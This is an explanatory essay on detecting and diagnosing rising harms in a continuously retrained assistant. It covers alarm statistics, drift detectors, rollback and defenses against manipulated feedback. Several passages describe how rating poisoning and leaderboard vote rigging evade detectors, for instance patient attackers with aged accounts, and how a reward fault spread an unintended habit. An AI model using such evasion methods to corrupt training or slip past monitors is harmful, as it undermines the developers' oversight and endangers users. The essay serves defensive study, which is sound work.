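The developer of the invented assistant can distinguish changes in what users ask about from changes in the model by setting the expected count at 0.9% of that day's conversations about stopping a medicine. If a news story raises these conversations from 1,000 to 1,500, the expected count rises from 9 to 13.5, so 13 or 14 cases would be normal. The increase still matters, because four or five more people a day are getting bad advice. The developer should therefore set one alarm on the total count, to show when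 more people are at risk, and another on the adjusted count, where an alarm suggests that the model has got worse.

### Watching 200 harms at once

A real developer would watch many harms. If 200 of them each have a daily false alarm chance of 0.24%, the developer can expect

200 × 0.0024 = 0.48

false alarms a day, or one about every two days. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee has the same gap: it covers each monitor over time, but not a whole set of monitors. Vaccine researchers face this too. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes monthly MaxSPRT tests of 15 health outcomes in US children, and treats a signal only as the result of rapid screening.

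Suppose all 200 harms have the same numbers as the medical advice, and the developer wants no more false alarms in total than rule one produces for a single harm. The developer would have to raise rule one's cutoff for each harm from 19 to 25 cases in a day. The average delay would grow from 11 days to about 310, making the rule too slow to be useful.

Rules that accumulate evidence work much better for this many harms. To keep the lifetime chance of any false alarm across all 200 harms at 1%, the developer can raise rule three's threshold from 100 to 20,000. Evidence grows exponentially after a rise, so the higher threshold adds only about five days to the delay, bringing it to about 11 days from a fresh start. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 11 to 24 has much the same effect. These adjustments work even if the harms tend to rise and fall together.

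The developer could also reserve half of the 1% false alarm risk for the ten most dangerous harms. Each of those would have a threshold of 2,000 and a delay of about nine days, while each of the other 190 would have a threshold of 38,000 and a delay of about 12 days. The total risk of a false alarm would stay the same.

The sum of all the counts is also worth monitoring. If an update made the assistant slightly more agreeable and every harm rose by 5%, each count would go from 9 to 9.45 a day, and none of the 200 monitors would be likely to detect the change. The sum would go from 1,800 to 1,890. An e-process designed for a 5% rise would typically detect that in about three days, provided the harms vary independently and the baseline is accurate to well within 5%.

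### Whether to restart at each update

With daily retraining, resetting the evidence at each new checkpoint would be a serious mistake, even though the old counts came from a different model. Rules two and three would never have more than one day of evidence, so both would need 23 or more cases in a single day to raise an alarm. After the rise, that would take 87 days on average.

Resetting less often weakens the false alarm guarantee instead. Rule three's 1% limit applies to each start separately, so with 52 weekly restarts the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 41%. Silva and Maro report that some vaccine studies restarted their error budget as though they had used none of it, and call this unsatisfactory.

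Resets also hide slow increases in harm. If each daily update makes the harm 1% more common, the average count rises from 9 to 13.5 in 41 days. A CUSUM that isn't reset at each update starts to climb steadily after about three weeks, once the average passes 11.1. If the developer reset the total and measured a new baseline after every update, the CUSUM might never raise an alarm.

It is better to start a new process at each update and keep all the old ones running, as the combined e-processes already do when updates are daily. The newest process responds to a sudden fault in the latest checkpoint, while the older ones accumulate evidence of a decline across many updates.

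The baseline should stay fixed too, although it will eventually need recalculating. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn, drift or face users who adapt to them. For example, when a regulator's new advice about a drug changes which answers count as harmful, reviewers should recalculate the baseline using stored conversations from the original weeks rather than recent ones.

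## Finding the cause of a confirmed rise

Suppose the CUSUM has raised an alarm, and the count of harmful medical advice from the invented assistant has stayed high since. The developer knows something has changed, but the alarm doesn't identify the cause. Reviewers may have become stricter. More users may be asking about stopping their medicines. Honest users may be giving bad advice high ratings because they like it, or somebody may be manipulating the ratings. Rolling back the model won't help if the only change is stricter reviewing, nor will blocking a few accounts if thousands of honest users like the bad advice.

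### Drift detectors measure size, not cause

A drift detector doesn't identify the cause of a change any better than a daily count does. Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift cover any change in the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, whichever part of the process behind the data has changed. Barboza instead sorts drift by its causal origin and generates artificial data in which researchers know that origin, but a developer with real data has to work it out.

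Attackers can make the cause harder to find, because manipulation can look like drift. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five programs on a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices, corrupted the training data to different degrees, and ran drift detectors on the programs' output. The number of alarms did not reliably rise with the number of corrupted examples. One program set off 13 alarms with clean data, 13 when 40% of the training labels were wrong, and 10 when all of them were wrong. At the same three levels, another program set off 0, 15 and 10 alarms, and a third set off 13, 3 and 10. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating drift as "conclusive proof" of poisoning.

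The researchers also checked whether the alarms coincided with poisoned examples. None did when the attack used wrong labels, and 1 of 24 did in one run with added noise. These figures are hard to interpret. If every training label is wrong, any alarm on the training data must coincide with a wrong label, so the detector was probably monitoring separate test data. The alarm counts are more informative, but the researchers have not yet compared repeated runs.

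### A detector built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that responds to real changes but not to poisoned data. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress examples and rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar data more accurately than unfamiliar data, so the detector tracks the network's error over successive small batches. It signals drift when the trend up to one batch no longer helps predict the trend up to the next.

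Two additions protect this detector from poisoned data. One limits how much extreme examples can change the network's weights during training. The other models noise so that the network can switch off inputs that look corrupted.

The test used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. In some runs, the researchers gave 5% to 25% of the examples a wrong label. In others, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each a coherent group of 250 invented examples. They paired their detector and five established ones with the same type of classifier, and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed as the poisoning increased.

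The new detector came first on all 12 streams against both kinds of attack. Against false concepts, it scored 0.60 to 0.90 on the paper's robustness measure, while the best rival on each stream scored 0.26 to 0.74. These scores are mainly useful for ranking, because the published formula defines a loss, which should be low, but the paper treats high scores as good. The detector also came first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. Without its limit on extreme examples and its noise model, it was only slightly better than its rivals. The limit helped more against scattered wrong labels, and the noise model helped more against false concepts.

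These results are impressive, but the attacks were simulated and small. Even 100 false concepts make up only 2.5% of a stream of a million examples. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that attacks come and go and contribute a small share of the data, while real drift becomes increasingly common. They consider equal shares of honest and malicious data highly unlikely, but equal shares are quite possible on a subject with only about 20 honest ratings a day, such as stopping a medicine. The detector has also never been tested on feedback about a language model's answers, where there is often no single right label.

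An attacker may also target the detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied malware classifiers paired with a drift detector that sends the most unusual files (500 in most of their experiments) to human analysts. The attacker has to make a malicious file look harmless to the classifier and also keep it out of the analysts' batch. In their tests, some attacks that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector, a good reason to build the two differently. But the defender also retrains on the most unusual files in this setup, so an attacker can get poisoned files into the training data by making them unusual.

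### Checking the measurement first

A better classifier could produce the whole rise even if the assistant hasn't changed, and this is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose the true rate stayed at 15 per million while the developer replaced a classifier that caught 60% of cases with one that caught 90%. Reviewers would have confirmed 9 cases a day before the switch and 13.5 after it. The developer can test this by running both classifiers on the same week of conversations and having reviewers check the flags from each.

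To find out whether the reviewers have changed, the developer can have them review old conversations again. During the baseline weeks, reviewers rejected about 1,000 flags a day. The developer can mix 2,000 of those rejected conversations into this week's work, with the dates removed. If stricter reviewing explains the whole rise, today's reviewers should confirm about 4.5 of every 1,000 as harmful, or about 9 in total. If they confirm none, stricter reviewing is almost certainly not the whole explanation, because if it were, the chance of confirming none would be e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000. If they confirm 4 or 5, stricter reviewing may explain about half of the rise.

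The same test works for a change in the written definition of the harm. Reading 2,000 conversations takes about 67 hours, or one day for eight reviewers, which is little work compared with any of the later steps. The test requires the developer to have kept the rejected flags as well as the confirmed cases.

### Testing both models on old and new conversations

If the measurement is sound, the developer next checks whether the users or the model changed. The developer takes one set of conversations from the baseline weeks and another from after the rise, and cuts each conversation off at a user's message. The frozen reference model and the current model then each write the next reply for every conversation in both sets. Comparing the four rates of harmful replies separates the main explanations for the rise. The rates below are invented and are per million replies.

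| Reference model, old conversations | Reference model, new conversations | Current model, old conversations | Current model, new conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | Users changed |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | The model changed |
| 10 | 12 | 12.5 | 15 | Both changed |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | The model got worse at something users have only recently begun to ask about |

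The last pattern might appear if a new weight-loss drug became popular and the assistant learned bad advice about it from the first few ratings. A developer who tested both models only on old conversations would miss it.

The comparison can mislead if the new conversations contain earlier replies by the current model. If one of those replies hinted that the user could stop taking their tablets, the reference model may repeat the suggestion. Using only the first message of each conversation avoids this. The comparison can also mislead if the two models have different system prompts or search different documents. If the rise disappears when the current model runs with the old prompt, the cause is the prompt and not the training.

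The main problem is cost. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates that the developer wants to tell apart. For a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power), each of the four cells needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

replies. For 10 and 15 per million, that is about 8 million replies per cell, or over 31 million in total. The invented assistant takes a month to write that many for its users.

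Using prompts that are more likely to produce the harm greatly reduces the number of replies needed. If the harm is 100 times as common on the chosen prompts, at 1,000 and 1,500 per million, the formula gives about 78,000 replies per cell. On questions directly about stopping a medicine, where the invented assistant goes wrong 1% or 1.5% of the time, it gives about 7,800. Even then, people would need around 1,000 hours to read the replies for all four cells, so a classifier would have to screen the replies first. Reviewers should also read some of the unflagged replies from each model, because the current model may have learned to hint at advice that the reference model gives openly.

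A chosen set of prompts shows how well each model answers, but not how often users ask such questions. The developer can measure that by counting conversations on the topic, without generating any replies. If conversations about stopping a medicine rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a day, a single day's count will show it, because chance typically moves the count by only about 32. The bigger risk is choosing the wrong prompts, since the new cases may come from people asking about side effects, or about what to do when they can't afford a prescription. The developer should therefore read the recent confirmed cases before choosing the prompts.

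Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* suggests another way to save effort, which is to exaggerate the difference between two models so that rare behaviors introduced by training show up more often. This could help the developer find what kind of prompt to test. It can't replace the four-cell comparison, because an exaggerated model doesn't misbehave at the same rate as the one people use.

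### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best public example of such a diagnosis, though the habit it describes was harmless. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI didn't find the rise alarming then, but investigated again when GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often.

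Staff first found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in the rest. If goblins had become popular among users generally, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

They then examined the rewards by comparing answers to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This was a reward fault, because nobody had intended to reward those mentions.

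The developer of the invented assistant could run the same check on pairs of answers about stopping a medicine. If the bad answer in each pair gets the higher reward, training is reinforcing the harm, although the developer can't tell from this check whether honest or dishonest ratings are responsible.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't obviously explain why the model mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. This suggests that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. A developer who looks for the cause of a harm only in feedback on the subject of that harm could therefore miss it.

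OpenAI's evidence is convincing, but the company doesn't report a training run in which it removed only the suspect reward. The investigation was slow, even though software can easily count a word like "goblin". GPT-5.5 started training before staff found the cause, and it showed the same behavior.

### Retraining without the suspect feedback

If the model has changed, the developer can test whether a particular group of ratings caused the change by retraining without them. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) did this with a planted behavior. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt mentioned "frobnitz", by giving a bonus to answers that contained the word. Nautiyal then removed the examples that had earned the bonus and retrained.

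In three runs, the share of test prompts that produced the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference in any run. Nautiyal did these runs before introducing checks that later caught a faulty run, so the results call for some caution, but faults in the runs would not easily explain the difference from random removal.

The invented assistant's developer could do something similar. Suppose the rise began soon after day 40, and a group of accounts that started rating on day 41 looks suspicious. The developer goes back to day 40's checkpoint and repeats the next 30 daily updates three times, once with all the ratings, once without the suspect ratings, and once without an equal number of other ratings chosen at random from the same subject. The subject has to match because removing unrelated ratings, such as those of pasta recipes,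 would probably have little effect on answers about medicines. The developer then tests each version on the same questions about stopping a medicine.

Each version needs several training runs. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test replies. So if a single retrained model shows less of the harm, the reduction may be due to chance. Three runs of each version would take 270 updates, nine times the training the assistant went through that month.

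The developer should judge the results with questions from a trusted source, not with ratings held back from the same days. Pawlak and colleagues found that the damage from training on a poisoned batch showed only on clean test data. The models still did reasonably well on validation examples from the same batch, because those contained the same poison.

If the harm falls only when the suspect ratings are missing, those ratings probably caused at least part of it. If it doesn't fall, they may still have contributed. In one of Nautiyal's runs, the model still produced the planted word for about 65% of the test prompts after the removal, because an earlier stage of training had also taught the model that word. The harm may also continue if the developer has found only some of the accounts manipulating the ratings, for example 20 out of 40.

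Retraining also can't recreate exactly what would have happened without the suspect ratings. By day 50, users were reacting to answers from a model that had already changed, and a model trained without those ratings would have received different ones. The problem is worse for a loop like Cursor's, whose calculation is valid only for answers from the current version of the model. The comparison becomes less reliable the longer the period the developer has to repeat.

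### Choosing which feedback to remove

A developer can't retrain once for every group of ratings it might leave out, so it needs a shortlist. Attribution methods try to provide one by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behavior. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, includes a test in which some training examples contain false facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". It reports that removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often, and that attribution methods chose better examples to remove than simpler methods did.

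Nautiyal found these methods much less reliable in reinforcement learning. The methods compare the adjustment that an example makes to the weights with the adjustment that would produce the behavior. They found the training steps responsible over four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their adjustments, without reference to the planted word, did at least as well in two of the three runs. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual answers instead of whole steps, the best method changed from run to run. In one case, a fresh set of answers from the same model reversed the result.

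The developer can use attribution scores to choose which data to remove, but the scores aren't evidence that anyone did something wrong. Simpler groups, such as ratings from new accounts or from the week before the rise, may be just as useful. The developer should choose only a few groups, before seeing any results, because each extra one adds another chance that a harmless group will appear to have caused the rise.

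Sometimes no small group of ratings caused the rise. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, which found sycophancy spread so widely through a set of preference data that filtering it out meant losing much of the data. If removing any random tenth of the ratings reduces the harm a little, and no small group of ratings has a large effect, the likely cause is a fault in the reward rather than a small group of attackers.

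### Signs of coordination

A clear result from retraining shows that certain ratings caused the harm, but not that anyone intended it, because honest ratings can teach the same bad advice. To distinguish a reward fault from manipulation, the developer has to look at who gave the ratings and when.

| Sign of manipulation | Innocent explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few accounts, or many new ones, supply most of the ratings | A news story brought in new users | See whether new accounts also rate more answers on other subjects |
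| The ratings arrive close together | The app asked many users for a rating at the same time | Compare the timing of ratings on other subjects |
| They all push the same advice about one drug | A regulator has changed its advice | Look for an outside event, and see how the same accounts rate other answers |
| Doctors disagree with the ratings | Patients like hearing that they can stop | See whether doctors disagree just as much with long-standing users |

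None of these signs is conclusive. Disagreement with doctors is especially weak evidence of manipulation, because a reward fault would also produce it. But the disagreement does show that the ratings are bad training data, whatever the motive behind them.

Researchers have tested more formal methods on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In simulations, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. Its main test asks how likely a user's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user. If that user's votes are x₁ to xₙ, and they are independent, the likelihood is

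L = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂) × … × Pr(xₙ).

The researchers calculate the same number for many simulated ordinary users, and flag anyone whose votes are less likely than 99% of theirs.

The likelihood test catches an attacker who always votes for one chatbot and chooses at random between the others. An attacker who follows the public ranking when voting on the others easily avoids detection. The researchers therefore suggest publishing slightly wrong rankings, so that anyone who copies them also copies the errors. More errors make attackers easier to catch but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that the test detects crude rigging but has trouble with a subtler strategy. Filtering out anomalous votes reduced the effect of the rigging, but the favored chatbot still rose more than six places.

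Attackers can't see how other people rate the invented assistant's answers, so they have less to copy. This helps the developer, but most users rate too few answers about medicines for such a test to be very informative. If 10,000 honest people rate answers each day, a 1% cutoff will also wrongly flag about 100 of them.

### Turning the evidence into odds

The developer needs to combine these signs without overstating them. One way is to start with the odds of manipulation before seeing the evidence, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each piece:

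odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂.

A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there was manipulation, divided by the chance of seeing it if there wasn't.

Pawlak and colleagues provide enough figures to estimate one for a real detector. The detector compares a model's internal activity before and after training on a new batch, and flags the batch if the change looks larger than for a batch known to be clean. It caught 80% of the simpler attacks, and its overall accuracy was 92.3%. Labelling every batch clean would have been almost as accurate, because 92% of the test batches were clean.

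Judging by the figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 6.6% of clean batches, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was 0.80/0.066, or about 12. For a subtler attack, it caught 60% with an accuracy of 86.2%, and the ratio was only about 5. The tests used image classifiers, and the ratio could be quite different for a chatbot's ratings.

For the invented assistant, suppose that 1 rise in harm comes from manipulation for every 50 that don't. The developer finds that new accounts supplied most of the ratings behind the bad advice. If this happens in 60% of manipulated cases and 3% of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. The ratings also arrived in a burst, which happens in 50% of manipulated cases and 5% of innocent ones, for a ratio of 10. The odds are now

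1/50 × 20 × 10 = 4,

or 4:1 in favor of manipulation, a probability of 80%.

This calculation treats the new accounts and the burst as independent, but they probably aren't. A news story about AI and medicines could bring in new users and make them all rate answers on the same day. Suppose that bursts occur in only 5% of all innocent cases but in 40% of innocent cases with many new accounts. In manipulated cases, they still occur 50% of the time. Once the developer knows about the new accounts, the burst adds a ratio of only 50/40, or 1.25, and the odds are

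1/50 × 20 × 1.25 = 0.5,

or 1:2, a probability of 33%. The observations are the same as before, but manipulation has gone from likely to unlikely.

Searching for suspicious groups causes a similar error. If each innocent group has a 3% chance of looking suspicious, staff who examine 50 independent innocent groups have a 78% chance of finding at least one that does. They can't judge that group as if it were the only one they examined. It is safer to test any suspicion the search raises on ratings from a later week.

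The rates in this example are invented, and no developer seems to have published real ones for a chatbot's feedback. A developer can estimate some of them from its past alarms, but it may have very few confirmed attacks to use. It should therefore recalculate the odds with less favorable guesses before relying on them. For example, with prior odds of 1:500, even the independent calculation gives only 2:5, a probability of 29%.

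### How sure to be before acting

Whether 4:1 is good enough depends on what the developer plans to do. Let A be the cost of acting when the ratings were honest, and B the cost of not acting when they were manipulated. If p is the probability of manipulation, acting has the lower expected cost when

p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p/(1 − p) > A/B.

So the odds of manipulation have to be higher than A/B. With invented costs, the thresholds might look like this:

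| Action | Cost if the ratings were honest (A) | Cost of not acting if they were manipulated (B) | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the ratings | 1 | 10 | 1:10 |
| Suspend the accounts | 50 | 5 | 10:1 |
| Publicly accuse someone | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000:1 |

Quarantine means keeping the ratings out of training without deleting them. Doing this by mistake causes little harm, because the developer can put the ratings back if they turn out to be honest. Suspending an account is worse for an innocent person, who may rely on the assistant, and it achieves less once the ratings are in quarantine. Publicly accusing someone does almost nothing to protect the model, and a false accusation could ruin that person's reputation.

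At odds of either 4:1 or 1:2, the developer should therefore quarantine the ratings but take no action against the accounts. Raising the odds from 1:2 to 10:1 would take new, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, and raising them from 1:2 to 1,000:1 would take a ratio of 2,000. Patterns in ratings are unlikely to provide evidence that strong. It would more likely come from a message recruiting people to submit false ratings, or a record of payments to them.

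To act against a person, the developer also needs evidence about that person, not only about the group. Suppose the developer is certain that somebody organized an attack, and 40 accounts fit the pattern. If 30 belong to the attack and 10 to ordinary users who happened to join that week, the odds that any one account took part are only 3:1, and suspending all 40 would lock out 10 innocent people.

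A low threshold for quarantine has a drawback too, because at odds of 1:10, ten out of eleven quarantined groups would be honest. This matters most after a real change, such as a drug's withdrawal, when quarantining the ratings of the first users to object to the old advice will delay a correction the assistant needs. An attacker could also copy an honest group's habits to get that group's ratings thrown out. Before leaving a group in quarantine for long, the developer should have doctors check whether the users are right.

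### Cases that ratings can't settle

Some campaigns are both organized and sincere. For example, a patients' group whose members believe a blood pressure drug has harmed them might ask them to try the assistant and rate its answers. Hundreds might then open accounts on the same evening and rate down every answer that tells people to keep taking the drug. An attacker who wanted to spread false advice could produce the same ratings. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations would then be 1, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't change it.

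The two cases differ only in the members' intentions, which a thumbs-down doesn't record. The developer can look for the group's message to its members or ask some of them why they took part. But it can decide what to teach the model without knowing their motives. It shouldn't use the ratings to train the assistant to give advice that doctors conclude is dangerous, even if the ratings are sincere. If the group is right about the drug, the developer should correct the assistant's current advice, no matter who organized the campaign.

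A patient attacker who imitates ordinary users is harder to deal with. Someone with 100 accounts, each a year old, could have them behave normally except that every five days each account rates one answer about stopping a medicine. That adds 20 ratings a day, as many as honest users supply on the subject, with no burst of ratings and no unusually busy account. Hu and Duan's proof about frequent attacks that push in one direction suggests better detectors may not solve this. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Chatbot Arena researchers, reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds, calling it "almost unfeasible" to stop a rich attacker who hires many real people to vote.

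The developer can still make such an attack more expensive. The same researchers estimate an attacker's running costs as

(N/m) × cost per account + N × cost per action,

where N is the number of actions needed and m is the number that each account can take before it is blocked or looks suspicious. Halving m doubles the number of accounts that the attacker has to buy or build up. But a strict limit also silences honest users who rate often.

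No single cutoff for calling something manipulation would suit every developer. The independent evidence in the example has a combined likelihood ratio of 200. For a product that people attack often, with prior odds of 1:5, that evidence gives odds of 40:1, enough to suspend accounts under the invented costs. For an obscure product with prior odds of 1:2,000, it gives 1:10, which is barely enough to quarantine the ratings. The costs also differ between products, since losing a day's honest ratings does much less harm with a recipe assistant than with one that has just started to learn about a drug recall.

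## Stopping, repairing and re-approving updates

Finding the cause of a rise can take weeks, and in the invented example about five extra people a day get harmful medical advice in the meantime. The developer therefore has to act before it knows whether the ratings, the users or the reviewers have changed. Its first steps should be reversible, in case they prove unnecessary.

### Pausing while the cause is uncertain

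Pausing training keeps the model from getting worse, but users are still talking to the checkpoint that gives the bad advice, so the developer also has to return to an earlier one. The last day the CUSUM total was zero is a rough estimate of when the rise began, and going back another week makes sense in case the change was gradual. Staff should test the old checkpoint on recent questions about stopping medicines before releasing it, because it may handle a new drug badly.

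A filter can help within hours. The classifier described earlier flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. If the assistant replaced every flagged answer with advice to see a doctor, harmful answers would fall from 15 a day to 1.5, and about 1,000 users a day would lose a harmless answer. That seems acceptable for a few weeks. But training has to stay paused while the filter is on. Otherwise, the only harmful answers users could rate would be those the filter missed, and the model could learn to write more of them.

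Before changing anything, staff should copy the current weights, the system prompt and every rating waiting for the next update. They also need to suspend automatic deletion of conversations on the subject. If the rise began on day 41 and the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, staff who start investigating on day 70 have one day to save the earliest of those conversations.

A loop like Cursor's needs feedback on the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data also raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. A developer that pauses such a loop can't save up three weeks of ratings to train on later, and will probably have to throw most of them away.

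### When rollback isn't enough

Rollback works when the fault is in the weights, the earlier checkpoint is sound, and nothing outside the weights will bring the fault back. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o roughly met these conditions, but a rollback of the invented assistant may not.

If the developer returns to the checkpoint from day 40 but restarts training with the ratings from days 41 to 70 still in the queue, the model will learn to give the same bad advice again. Removing the ratings from suspicious accounts may not prevent this, since honest users who liked the bad answers also rated them highly.

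Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each update and testing for poisoning afterward. If the test is positive, the developer restores the old weights and skips that data. The developer needs to catch the problem early, because later clean updates don't necessarily repair the damage. In one of their experiments, an image classifier scored 62% on the classes it learned after a poisoned step, compared with 70% without the poisoning, even though all the later images were clean. A developer who finds the poison late should therefore discard the later updates too.

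Rollback also does not help people who have already acted on the advice. At 15 cases a day for 30 days, 450 people receive it, 150 more than at the baseline rate. If 30% follow it, as assumed earlier, 135 people have stopped a medicine. Some will return to the same conversation, where the old model may repeat the bad advice because it is still in the context. So the developer also has to correct stored conversations and memories, and warn the users.

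A slow decline leaves no obvious checkpoint to go back to. If each daily update made the harm 1% more common, going back a week would lower its rate by only about 7%. If the decline began because a drug was withdrawn from the market, rollback could restore advice that has since become dangerous.

### Limiting what any group of users can teach

A cap limits how much one account can contribute to an update. Suppose 20 honest users each rate one answer about stopping a medicine, and an attacker submits 20 ratings from two accounts. If only one rating per account counts for each subject each day, the attacker's share of the ratings falls from 50% to 9% (2 of 22).

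An attacker with 20 accounts gets around this, so the developer could also cap groups, such as accounts less than a month old. If older accounts have a total weight of h on a subject, and new accounts may supply at most a share c, the new accounts together get a weight of at most

ch/(1 − c).

With h = 20 and c = 20%, that is 5, so each of the attacker's 20 ratings counts as a quarter of a rating. This reduces the total effect of the poisoned ratings, which adding clean data may not do.

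The evidence for caps is mostly indirect. The Chatbot Arena researchers' cost formula shows that caps make an attack more expensive, but not how much they reduce what a model learns from it. Caps also limit the influence of some of the most useful people. A pharmacist who corrects ten answers a day would count no more than someone who rates one, and patients who open an account to report a side effect would count least.

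Delaying the use of feedback, say by two weeks, gives staff time to examine the accounts and makes attackers wait to see whether they succeeded, as Bursztein recommends. It doesn't help the harm alarm catch manipulated ratings before the model trains on them, because the harm appears only after that training. But if staff discover an attack some other way, the model won't yet have trained on the last two weeks of its ratings. The drawbacks are that the model trains on stale data, which Jackson and colleagues want to avoid, and that users who are right about a drug recall wait two weeks for their feedback to be used.

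Checking feedback against trusted raters looks more promising for medical advice, because rare subjects are easy to attack but also quick to check. At two minutes each, a doctor could review all 40 of the day's ratings on stopping a medicine in 80 minutes, and the developer could train only on those the doctor agrees with. Trusting an account because it has agreed with doctors before would be riskier, since an attacker can agree with them on everything except the targeted subject. Even direct review would discard the ratings of patients who notice a side effect before their doctors do.

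Robust averaging changes the training step. The developer divides the accounts into groups, calculates the change to the weights that each group's feedback would produce, and uses the median change for each weight instead of the mean. If the change to a weight is 0 for nine groups and 10 for one, the mean is 1 but the median is 0. This works as long as attackers control fewer than half of the groups. Korycki and Krawczyk's drift detector, which limits extreme examples, gives some support for a related idea.

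The median works poorly for rare subjects. If the developer divides accounts into 100 groups, 20 honest people who rate answers about stopping a medicine can be in at most 20 of them. The other 80 groups propose almost no change on that subject, so the model learns almost nothing from the 20 people, even if they are right. Grouping only the people who rated that subject would fix this, but then an attacker with half the ratings could control half the groups.

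### Staying close to the reference model

The developer can also penalize updates that move the model far from its reference. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes

average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models distribute their answers, and is zero if they are identical.

Usama and Qadir (2026) provide good evidence in *Where Did the Update Go?* that this distance matters. They gave language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights narrow updates, for example on medicine, and counted how many multiple-choice answers changed on the intended subject and on others. Only 7% to 36% of the changed answers were on the intended subject. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers on other subjects but raised accuracy on them by 1.1 percentage points, so accuracy alone would have made it look harmless.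 Across 256 trained models, the number of unintended changes closely followed the KL on the other subjects (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The usual ways of keeping a model close to its predecessor, including lower learning rates and a stronger KL penalty, either left too many unintended changes or removed much of the intended one. Training the new model to reproduce the old model's answers to unlabeled prompts, in the same format as real use, worked better. This cut unintended changes to between a third and a seventh in the main tests, though one of two models lost part of a small medical gain.

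The method doesn't yet cover conversation. When Usama and Qadir changed only how they batched the chat prompts, the model gave a substantially different response 11% to 21% of the time. With that much noise, no update could pass a test for unintended changes.

A limit on average distance would also miss a rare harm. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer to questions about stopping a medicine rises from 1% to 1.5%. The smallest KL that allows this change on those questions is

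0.015 × ln(0.015/0.01) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.99) ≈ 0.0011.

These questions make up 0.1% of conversations, so the average over all conversations is about 0.000001. The developer would need a separate limit for medical questions. When medical advice changes, the developer would have to relax that limit, or the penalty would pull the assistant back toward the old advice.

Strong limits can do harm when they preserve the wrong thing. When Pawlak and colleagues made such a limit ten times stronger, a poisoned step did less damage to later learning (7.4%, down from 12.6%) but more damage to earlier learning (7.1%, up from 3.1%).

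### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

An attacker who watches the model can adjust to any of these defenses. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates the most damage such an attacker could do. In its setup, each new data point has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned. The attacker sees everything about the model and the data, and chooses each poisoned value from a limited range.

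The simplest case is a system that estimates an average. Each new value z moves the estimate θ a small step η toward it:

θ(new) = (1 − η)θ + ηz.

If an attacker poisons a fraction ε of the data, and each poisoned value is at most r away from the true average μ, they can shift the estimate's long-run average by at most ε × r, however they time the attack. With 1% of the data poisoned and r = 10, the shift is at most 0.1. Bose and colleagues prove bounds on the squared error, which also includes random variation, and on the error of linear classifiers, then use these bounds to choose safer training settings. In tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the bound allowed.

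These guarantees do not cover large language models. The closest test used a linear formula to predict how helpful people would find an answer, based on features from a fixed language model. Extending the method to deep learning is future work. The assumption of a small, fixed ε is also doubtful for the invented assistant, since an attacker could supply half of the ratings about stopping a medicine. With ε at 50%, the bound in the simple case rises from 0.1 to 5.

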